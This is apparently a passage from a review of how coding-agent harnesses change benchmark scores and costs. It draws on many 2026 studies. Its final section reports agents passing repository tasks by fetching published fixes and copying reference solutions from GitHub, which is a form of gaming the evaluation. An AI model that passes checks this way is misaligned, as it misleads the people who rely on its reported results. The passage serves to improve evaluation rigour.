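These parts change quickly. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the April and July 2026 source code of eight harnesses and found that they had copied features from one another and moved rules from prompt text into configuration settings. A result for a named harness therefore applies only to the version tested.

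### One bug in two harnesses

Suppose a date function in a large repository accepts 29 February in non-leap years, and a model has to fix it. The model could work in mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool is the Linux shell, or in a full product such as Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes the main differences between the two.

In mini-SWE-agent, the model receives the bug report and searches the repository with a shell command. It prints the file, then uses another command, such as sed, to replace the faulty line. If the search pattern doesn't match the line, sed changes nothing and reports no error, so the model has to reread the file to notice. Each command runs in a new shell, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command. The harness adds the test output to the conversation. The run ends if the conversation outgrows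 the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

In Claude Code, every request includes long instructions and the definitions of all the tools. The model can write a plan first, then use separate tools to search, read and edit. The editing tool replaces an exact piece of text, so a failed match can return an error, and the model can correct the edit on the next turn. The harness automatically compresses long conversations so that the run can continue. If the compressed version omits the name of the failing test, the model has to find it again.

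Both runs could end with the same one-line fix, but the shell-only run depends more on the model using shell commands fluently and checking its own edits, while the other run depends more on its familiarity with the supplied tools.

### Instructions that keep a model working

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with a fixed loop and varied its planning instructions, tools and memory. They ran three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They tested 176 settings, running each task once per setting.

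The planning component prompts the model to write a plan, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and inserts the current plan into every request. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the smallest model's success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. That model's median run went from 5 turns to 40, and the share of its runs that ended without an edit fell from 69% to 28%.

The component may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the model from stopping early, whether or not the plans were good. A plain reminder to continue might have helped as much, but the study did not include one as a control.

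For the two strongest models, planning cut the cost on SWE-bench Verified by about 30%, mostly because they checked less after editing. Their success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, but neither drop was statistically significant.

### Tools and the form of their output

SWE-agent's comparison with a plain shell in 2024 provided early evidence for specially designed tools. The same team later released mini-SWE-agent, which has scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified with newer models and only a shell. The tasks and models differ, so the two results don't show what the tools contribute today.

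Fan and colleagues compared a full set of tools with a shell alone (success in percent):

| Model | SWE-bench, full tools | SWE-bench, shell | Terminal-Bench, full tools | Terminal-Bench, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

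The smallest model often called tools that the shell-only harness didn't have. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call. The model used the interface incorrectly in these runs but may still have been able to solve the tasks, and a harness that responded with a list of valid tools might have saved some of them. The largest Nemotron model did better with the shell, combining several operations in one command, and its cost on SWE-bench fell by 53%.

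Mistral had opposite results on the two benchmarks. In the shell-only condition, 33% of its SWE-bench runs ended without an edit, compared with 1% with the full tools. Its gain on Terminal-Bench is only six tasks. Removing the tools also removed an automatic check for syntax errors and a rule that the model must read a file before changing it, so the comparison covers the whole interface, not just the number of tools.

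With stronger models, the choice of tools seems to affect cost more than success. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 93 computation tasks and 100 repository tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times with each of three tool sets: its usual tools, a shell plus read-only file tools, and a single tool that runs Python and shell code in a persistent session.

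Using only the code tool changed pass rates by less than 3 points, and none of the differences was significant. It cost 25% less than the cheaper of the other two tool sets for Claude Code on computation, and 20% less for Codex on repository tasks. It cost 14% more for Claude Code on repository tasks, but that difference could be due to chance.

The transcripts suggest why the savings differed. On one task, Codex made three separate lookup calls with its usual tools, but with the code tool it put the same three lookups into one script and could limit what they returned. In another case, a broad search with the usual tools matched irrelevant data and filled the output to its maximum length. Claude Code had to write every edit as a Python script, and its output grew by 40%. An editing tool, like the human-designed robot functions in CaP-Bench, saves the model from writing out steps that the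 harness can perform.

Tool output can also be useless as feedback. In one mode, Agentless responds to every edit with the same success message, which gives the model no information about the edit. Harnesses can also differ in format, with one presenting actions, results and errors in separate fields and another merging them into a single chat history. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that the same model then receives different input, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to the model alone.

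### Memory in small and large context windows

A harness normally sends the conversation so far with every request, so memory handling matters most when the context window is small. Fan and colleagues compared no compression with four strategies. The most complete one first replaces long, older tool outputs with short markers, then summarises the oldest turns if the history is still too long. The table compares it with no compression on SWE-bench Verified (success in percent):

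| Model | 32k tokens, none | 32k tokens, compressed | 128k tokens, none | 128k tokens, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4 | 42.2 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 12.6 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

Without compression in the small window, the largest Nemotron model scored lowest of the four models. With compression, it easily beat both smaller Nemotron models. An evaluator who tested only without compression would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model writes better code.

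Compression helped mainly by letting runs continue. Without it, an average of 79% of runs overflowed the 32k context window and 9% overflowed the 128k window. None did with compression. The four compression strategies had similar success rates, so preventing overflow mattered more than how the harness did it. Some versions let the model retrieve the removed text, but in more than half of the settings with this option, no model used it.

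In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) found a similar pattern with a package of three changes. As the context window fills, the harness shortens old tool results but keeps the newest four in full. A detector warns the model when it repeats failed commands or rereads material without editing anything. Other rules correct predictable command problems, such as oversized setup output.

With a 20,480-token window, the package raised the number of tasks that Qwen3.6 solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a 262,144-token window, Qwen3.6 solved 102 tasks without the package and 101 with it. The package also helped three other models solve more tasks in the smaller window, with its rules unchanged.

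One run shows how the parts interact. On turn 5, a command returned 26,684 characters. By turn 32, the model had repeated an earlier call without editing any source code, and the harness sent it a warning to change its approach. From turn 60, the harness showed only 512 characters of the turn 5 result. Lewis didn't test the rules separately, so it is unclear how much the warnings contributed. The runs with the package also took about twice as many turns in total, so the gain reflects more work as well as better use of the window.

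With the much larger context windows of recent frontier models, memory handling may affect cost more than correctness. In *CTXAgent* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 worked through long sessions in Claude Code. When the window was set larger, its context grew to 688,000 tokens instead of 277,000 and the sessions cost 53% more, but the answers were the same.

### Limits, checks and stopping rules

A low output limit can cut off an edit, and the run may then fail if the harness doesn't let the model continue. A turn limit penalises models that work in small steps. Rules against repeated calls can save money but can also end useful work, such as checking repeatedly whether a slow server has started. In Fan and colleagues' harness, five identical calls in a row triggered a reminder, and eight identical failing calls ended the run. They kept these rules constant, so the study doesn't measure the rules'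 effect.

Stopping rules can also conflict with other parts of the harness. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a product that aborts a run as stuck if its context repeatedly fills up soon after compression. The researchers added a memory system whose instructions and tool definitions took up part of the context. This extra text triggered the rule, which stopped the agent after 14 turns of one phase. To continue, the researchers had to limit how much the agent could read at once. A score from the aborted run would have made the memory system look useless, even though the stopping rule had ended the run.

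Retry rules can let a model make several attempts that a leaderboard counts as one. By default, Agentless generates 20 patches independently and chooses one by majority vote. Aider returns test and style-check failures to the model for repair. Neither can be fairly compared with a single run of mini-SWE-agent.

### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Developers change many of these parts at once when they update a harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same copy of Qwen3-Next 80B. Each release made two attempts at each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

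The success rate varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, but average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The initial prompt grew by 8% and the number of turns by 18%. These increases compound because the harness resends the prompt and the growing history on every turn.

Some of the variation in success is probably noise. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of the tasks. At that rate, chance alone would spread the average success rates of 35 identical releases over about 10 percentage points, compared with the observed 16. Individual changes are therefore risky to explain. For example, success rose from 27% to 34% with one release. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that new default sampling settings and clearer tool definitions may have helped, but a jump of that size could easily occur by chance among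 34 transitions.

Changes in token use are easier to trace. One release rewrote the search tools and changed how the model received tool output. Token use rose by 52%, while success stayed at 26%. The project's automated tests had passed because they checked whether the software worked, not how an agent behaved with it.

The flat trend doesn't show that two years of harness development would be wasted on any model. The study covers only a few months of one product, and the product's developers may have designed later features for newer models. The researchers also stopped each run after ten minutes, which may have penalised releases that needed more turns.

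### Models tuned to one harness

The fit between model and harness can also come from training. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran open models in four harnesses. The two tuned models in the table had learned from recorded runs in OpenHands, an open-source harness (success on SWE-bench Verified in percent):

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
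| Qwen3 32B, before tuning | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, tuned from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, before tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, tuned from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's model scored 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, which left most runs with no usable action.

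Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that tuning causes the score differences between harnesses, because the untuned models' scores varied by fewer points. The contrast is less clear when the changes are measured as a proportion of each model's score. The untuned Qwen3 32B lost 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while the tuned Nebius model lost 59%. Both tuned models also beat their untuned versions in mini-SWE-agent, and SWE-Lego gained even more there than in OpenHands. The skills the models learned in tuning therefore carried over, though often only in part. The tuned models' OpenHands scores also come from earlier published work, so differences in set-up may account for some of the 29 points.

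The proposed cause is that the models learned OpenHands' planning conventions, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. Asking two tuned models to write a plan first raised their scores by about 2 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. Plans from stronger models helped more, but those plans may contain a better diagnosis of the bug. Neither result shows that planning conventions caused the losses, and the format problem in OpenCode shows that other mismatches can matter just as much.

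### Two meanings of capability

A model's capability can mean how well it performs under the same minimal conditions as other models, or how well the best system built around it performs. To measure the first, evaluators should give every model the same tools, short instructions, memory policy, limits and number of attempts. To measure the second, developers can adapt the tools to the model, compress its history and add checks or retries, if they report the cost. Better memory handling is then a legitimate advantage of the system, as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* argues, but not evidence of a better model.

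Testing every model under the same conditions still favors some models over others. In Fan and colleagues' SWE-bench results, Mistral led the largest Nemotron model by 3 points with the full tools and trailed it by 24 with only a shell. The shell-only comparison measures how well each model repairs software through a shell, which is a narrower skill than repairing software in general. It would also underrate the Nebius model for someone who planned to use it in OpenHands.

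Best-effort comparisons have a different weakness, because the result depends on how much work went into each harness. Some of that work may benefit several models. *HarnessCompass* (2026) started with a shell-only harness and improved it automatically using GPT-5.4. On tasks not used for the improvements, the finished harness also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.2% to 73.6%. But a harness developed around one model may not get the best performance from another.

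*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leaderboards record the versions of the harness, environment and dataset alongside the model, and that each submission include at least one test in which something other than the model changes. The results of such a test would depend heavily on which part is changed. For Mistral on SWE-bench with a 128k context window, removing memory compression lowered success by 1 point, while replacing the full tools with a shell lowered it by 23.

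## How large harness effects are

Some studies that run the same model in several complete harnesses find very large differences. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) first reported a spread of 23.8 points between six harnesses, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) first reported 27.4 points between five. Several other controlled studies found differences of only a few points, often too small to distinguish from chance.

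Both teams have since revised their benchmarks and now report smaller spreads. Most of the remaining disagreement depends on how well the evaluators connected each harness to the benchmark, how much results vary between identical runs, and which model is used with the harness.

### The large spreads and their revisions

The first version of Harness-Bench (May 2026) had 106 tasks from office work, data analysis and programming. Yao and colleagues ran each of eight models once in each harness. Average scores ranged from 52.4 for OpenClaw to 76.2 for NanoBot. Each score is a completion score multiplied by a process score, not a pass rate. A language model assigned the process score by judging how the agent worked. An agent with 80% on both would get 64%. The completion scores alone ranged over 21.6 points, so the judge accounts for little of the spread.

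The October version has 300 tasks, ten models and seven harnesses, and scores only the finished work. On the 274 tasks in its general set, the harness averages ranged from 60.2 to 67.4. NanoBot, the best harness in May, was the worst, although its version, the models and the tasks had all changed. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Without that model, the harness averages would differ by at most 4.6 points.

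Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B often called a file-reading tool that Goose does not have. But it did so on only 33 of the 261 tasks they inspected, too few to explain the whole gap.

Claw-SWE-Bench consists of 350 repository repairs in eight programming languages. In the first version (June 2026), the spread between harnesses was 12.5 points with GLM 5.1 and 27.4 with Qwen 3.6-flash. The September version covers seven harnesses and three models, with three runs of each combination. Its largest spread is 24.3 points, again with Qwen 3.6-flash. With 1,050 attempts per harness, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

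Harness effects also vary by model. The nanobot harness scored 10.3 points below the best harness with Qwen 3.6-flash, but only 2.1 points below it with the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Strong models are not always less sensitive to the harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores across four harnesses stayed within a point of each other.

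### Connecting a harness to the benchmark

OpenClaw is a general assistant that normally reports its results in messages. Claw-SWE-Bench, like SWE-bench, grades a patch, which lists the exact lines to remove and add, so OpenClaw needs an adapter to submit one. With a minimal adapter, the model wrote the patch as text in its final message. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the benchmark's software generated the patch from the changes.

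In the first version of the study, OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 solved 19.1% of the tasks with the minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. The revised figures, averaged over three runs, are 19.3% and 71.2%. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches failed to apply because of errors such as wrong line numbers. About 62% of the patches that did apply solved the task, compared with about 72% with the full adapter. Most of the 52-point difference therefore comes from the format of the answer. The full adapter also changed the instructions and the preparation of the workspace, which may explain some of the rest.

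Smaller faults of this kind can affect a comparison without being obvious. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, had to patch some task environments before two of their three harnesses would install. Those two harnesses also used a different copy of Node (the software that runs JavaScript) than the grader did, which crashed the grader in 13 runs. Those runs counted as failures.

Public leaderboards have even less control over such conditions. Gorinova and colleagues list Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6 that range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores from 33.9% to 49.6% for GPT-5 on the same benchmark. The gaps for Opus are larger than the stated uncertainty of the scores. But different teams submitted these results and may have used different reasoning settings or put different amounts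 of work into tuning, so the gaps can't be attributed entirely to the harness.

### How much identical runs differ

A rerun repeats the same tasks with the same model, harness and settings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

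An overall score can stay nearly the same across reruns even when individual test results change. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall scores from five reruns of GLM-5.1 had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

The flip rate, f, is the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. If the outcomes of n tasks are independent and neither run has an advantage, the difference between the two scores has this standard deviation:

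$$\text{SD of the difference} = \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

If 13% of tasks change outcome between two identical runs, the difference between the runs' scores has a standard deviation of 1.7 points on 445 tasks and 5.4 points on 45 tasks. Two identical runs on a 45-task benchmark will therefore often differ by two or three solved tasks.

Reporting the gap between the best and worst harness amplifies noise further. If seven harnesses were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest would differ by about 4 points on average. The 5-point gaps in the revised Harness-Bench come from single runs and could be mostly noise.

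Noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

### Swapping the harness compared with running it again

In October 2026, Liu and Han compared harness effects with the variation between reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and blocked internet access so that agents could not look up the published fixes. All seven models attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour. Four also attempted most or all of a larger set of 447 tasks, of which 445 could be scored.

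The table shows the number of hard tasks passed, with reruns separated by commas. Infrastructure faults reduced the number of scored tasks to 43 or 44 in two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 17, 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
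| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

No harness was best for every model. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three harnesses passed 24 in the second.

At the median, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, and a harness swap also changed 13%. A model swap changed 26%. The rerun figure includes two Claude Opus models, one of which had especially consistent runs. Without those two models, reruns changed 15.6% and harness swaps changed 13.3%.

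Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals ruled out average differences above 5 points. Equal flip rates alone don't prove that the harnesses are equally good, since a harness swap could change all the outcomes in the same direction, but here the changes mostly cancelled out.

Liu and Han also checked whether each harness reliably did better on particular tasks. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on the same task in both runs. The same harness did better both times in 5 of these cases, and the better harness switched in the other 7. That is about what chance would produce, although 12 cases are too few to rule out a moderate pattern. The agents also edited much the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun.

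On the larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses running the same model were within 5 points, even allowing for uncertainty. Results from a single run could still be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

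### The smallest difference a test can detect

A paired comparison of two harnesses depends only on the tasks where their outcomes differ, because a task that both pass or both fail doesn't favour either. Two runs on the 45 hard tasks disagreed on about six. If all six favoured the same harness, the result would be just significant at the usual 5% threshold, since chance alone would produce it about 3% of the time. If the runs disagreed on only five tasks and all five favoured the same harness, the figure would be about 6%, which is not significant.

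Liu and Han calculated that a comparison on these 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. At this rate of disagreement, no difference, however large, would have the customary 80% chance of being detected. On the larger set, a difference of about 5 points has that chance. The hard tasks can therefore show that harness effects are small on average across seven models, but they can't rule out a substantial effect for any one of them.

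### OpenCode and cut-off responses

The clearest harness effect in the study involved Qwen3.8-27B. On the larger set, the model passed 70.1% of tasks in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. In paired comparisons, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 percentage points below the other two harnesses.

The probable cause is a limit of about 32,000 tokens on a single response. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached this limit while still reasoning, before it wrote any code. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended with a cut-off response and 33 of them failed, nearly all without changing a file. In Claude Code, the limit cut off responses in 52 runs, but only one of those runs ended with a cut-off response, and 69% of the 52 passed.

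OpenCode's runs without a cut-off response passed about 76% of the time. If the 34 runs lost to cut-offs had done equally well, OpenCode would have gained about 25 tasks, or 5.6 points. This estimate is probably too high, because long reasoning may be a sign of a hard task.

Attempts to confirm the cause were inconclusive. Liu and Han reran 41 affected tasks with OpenCode modified to send Claude Code's prompt to continue. The pass rate was 63.4%, compared with 58.5% without the change. In another test, raising the limit to 131,000 tokens increased the number of successful runs from 86 to 99 out of 146. Neither gain was statistically significant. Even unmodified OpenCode passed more than half of the reruns on tasks it had previously failed, so the cut-offs vary from run to run. Each harness was run only once with this model on the larger set, so a rerun could change the size of the deficit.

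With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks over two runs, but by less than 2 points on the larger set. The 14-point lead is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks, so it probably overstates the true difference. Still, OpenCode's results relative to the other harnesses varied between models by more than chance would easily explain, and a harness that lowers one model's score can raise another's.

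A tight token limit can also make differences in token use look like differences in ability. In their first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses passed about 83% of the larger set. Liu and Han then rescored the runs, counting any that used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. Liu and Han applied the limit only after the runs had finished, and agents might behave differently if they were told about it.

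### Other controlled comparisons

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) compared Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 terminal tasks with one run each. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. With so few tasks, this is weak evidence that the harnesses perform equally well. For Qwen, the comparison between Goose and OpenCode was compatible with anything from a 12-point deficit to an 8-point lead.

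In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested whether models do better in their own developers' harnesses. The 80 tasks came from private repositories and recent programming contests, which reduced the risk that the models had seen the solutions in training. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and both also ran in a neutral harness called deepagents. Each model-harness combination made two attempts per task.

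Claude did 1.25 points worse in its developer's harness (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better (−4.4 to +6.9). For Claude, the average concealed two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points on the 61 repository tasks and led by 23.7 on the 19 contest tasks:

$$\frac{61}{80}\times(-9.0) + \frac{19}{80}\times 23.7 \approx -1.25$$

With a different mix of tasks, either harness could have come out ahead. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 solved every contest task in both harnesses, so the pattern needs a new test.

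SWE-Bench Pro V2 (October 2026) is a repaired version of an established benchmark. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on its 642 tasks in three harnesses, with one counted attempt per combination (percent solved):

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

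In the same study, the task explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Particular combinations of model and harness explained another 0.4%.

These shares understate the harness's importance because variance is based on squared differences. The harnesses' average scores across the three models differed by up to 3.0 points, and the models' average scores across the three harnesses differed by up to 8.5. The range for models was about three times as large as the range for harnesses, but the models' share of the variance was nine times as large.

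Dan and colleagues call the other 65% variation between task and run. Because they counted only one attempt per combination, it includes both chance and any tendency of a model or harness to suit particular tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly everything, so their scores could differ little between harnesses. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

### Why costs differ more than scores

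The harnesses in Liu and Han's study often differed more in cost than in success. The table shows the average cost of one attempt, with a rerun after the slash:

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard tasks (yuan) | 1.81 / 2.09 | 0.97 / 1.06 | 0.56 / 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard tasks (yuan) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set (yuan) | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
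| Claude Opus 5.5, hard tasks (dollars) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. It solved the task in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5, the costs differed by only 8%.

Most of the cost comes from input that the harness sends again at every step. If a harness sends P tokens of instructions and tool definitions each time, and the history grows by g tokens per step, a run of T steps uses roughly this much input:

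$$\text{input tokens} \approx TP + g\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with each step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the history grew by about 1,310 tokens per step in Claude Code and 1,040 in mini-SWE-agent, but the model took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. The formula gives about 8.7 million input tokens for Claude Code and 10.3 million for mini-SWE-agent, so mini-SWE-agent used more tokens despite its shorter instructions. Providers charge less for recently cached input, which reduces the cost of resending the instructions and history.

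Vats and Golev report a much larger difference. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although it took only slightly more turns. Part of this ratio probably comes from how the harnesses count tokens, which Vats and Golev name as a possible contributor. Their figures work out to only about 750 tokens per turn for Goose with Qwen, which is very little for an agent that has to resend its instructions and history. In the revised Harness-Bench, OpenCode used at most 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Goose with any model, and with some models it used fewer.

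A similar problem may affect an example that Vats and Golev cite from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper. By their account, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, using 256.9 million and 3.9 million input tokens respectively. The order of their figures matches the larger token total to the lower score, and Liu and Han also match the larger total to the lower score. But Vats and Golev describe a 65-fold token difference "for a 5.7-point accuracy gain", which could suggest that the extra tokens produced the gain.

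The smaller total, 3.9 million tokens, also looks too low. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* describes a leaderboard submission with 445 trials and a median of 755,000 input tokens per trial. A total of 3.9 million would average fewer than 9,000 tokens per trial. It may therefore leave out cached input, in which case the real difference would be much smaller than 65-fold.

Arjmandi found an accounting error of this kind in an earlier version of the private-suite study. Some agent software includes cached tokens in its input count, while other software reports them separately. The study's code added cached tokens to the input count in both cases. When the count already included them, the code recorded an input of 1,000 tokens, 950 of them cached, as 1,950.

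After the correction, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's, instead of the 2.6 times reported earlier. However, 58 runs had no usage record. Depending on how the missing spending was divided, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so it is uncertain which harness costs less per solved task.

### What a harness comparison has to state

Readers can interpret a difference between two harnesses only if the report includes:

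- **The model and its settings.** Gorinova and colleagues point out that a change in reasoning effort can alter the results even when the model's name and the agent's code stay the same.
- **The harness version and any changes to it.** Liu and Han installed a search program for OpenCode in advance because it could not download one offline. Without that program, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks, although a gap of that size on 45 tasks could be noise.
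- **How the evaluators chose the tasks.** Arjmandi's 80 tasks deliberately included all 24 on which the two developers' own systems had disagreed in an earlier test, so the averages don't describe a random sample of work.
- **The number of runs, a rerun of the same configuration, and an interval for the difference.** The report should also give the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect.
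- **The limits, and how many runs reached them.** It matters whether a run that reaches a limit still gets a grade. In Arjmandi's study, 22 of the 81 graded runs that reached the 20-minute limit had already produced a correct patch.
- **Cached input, other input and output as separate token counts.** The report should also give the prices used and the number of runs without usage records.

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode 1.18's pass rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than Claude Code 2.1's (90% interval 4.8 to 10.9) on about 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one run each and no reruns. The test could reliably detect differences of about 5 points. A cut-off response ended 34 of OpenCode's runs and one of Claude Code's.

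## How interaction can spoil the measurement

Comparing models or harnesses only makes sense if an agent that passes a task has actually done it. Searching the web, running tests and editing files help an agent solve a task, but they can also let it pass without solving it, by leading it to a published answer or showing it what the grader checks. The agent may do this without intending to deceive, because anything that makes the tests pass can look like progress to it.

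Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements for benchmarks. A benchmark has task validity if agents can succeed only by having the ability it targets. It has outcome validity if a passing grade means that the agent completed the task. Zhu and colleagues turned these requirements into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

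An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. The designers had deliberately made 38% of these tasks impossible, and the grader accepted an unchanged database as the correct response. Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to detect this kind of error. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues checked that an empty patch fails every task and the reference solution passes every task.

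### Finding the answer

Repository benchmarks reuse real bugs, so the fix is often public. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents had web access. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 runs (71%), and in nearly all of these the agent edited a file afterwards. Claude models fetched the fix in 4 of 445 runs. The DeepSeek and Qwen runs that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for runs that never used the network. This gap only roughly indicates how much the lookups raised the scores, because the agents may have looked up fixes for different kinds of tasks from those they solved alone. Liu and Han discarded all pass rates from the web-enabled runs and enforced the offline rule through the network settings instead of the prompt.

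While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two thirds. The original score could not show how many it could solve without copying. The team also cites a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Chance variation between runs would produce changes in both directions, so most of the 186 passes probably depended on leaked answers.

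In V2, the agent can reach only the model during its run, and the repository's history no longer contains the fix. The network restriction also cuts the agent off from documentation and software packages that a developer would normally use. Some tasks don't work offline at all. Liu and Han dropped eight tasks because the tests need a public web service, and Dan and colleagues have to restore network access during grading because 32 tasks download software at that stage.

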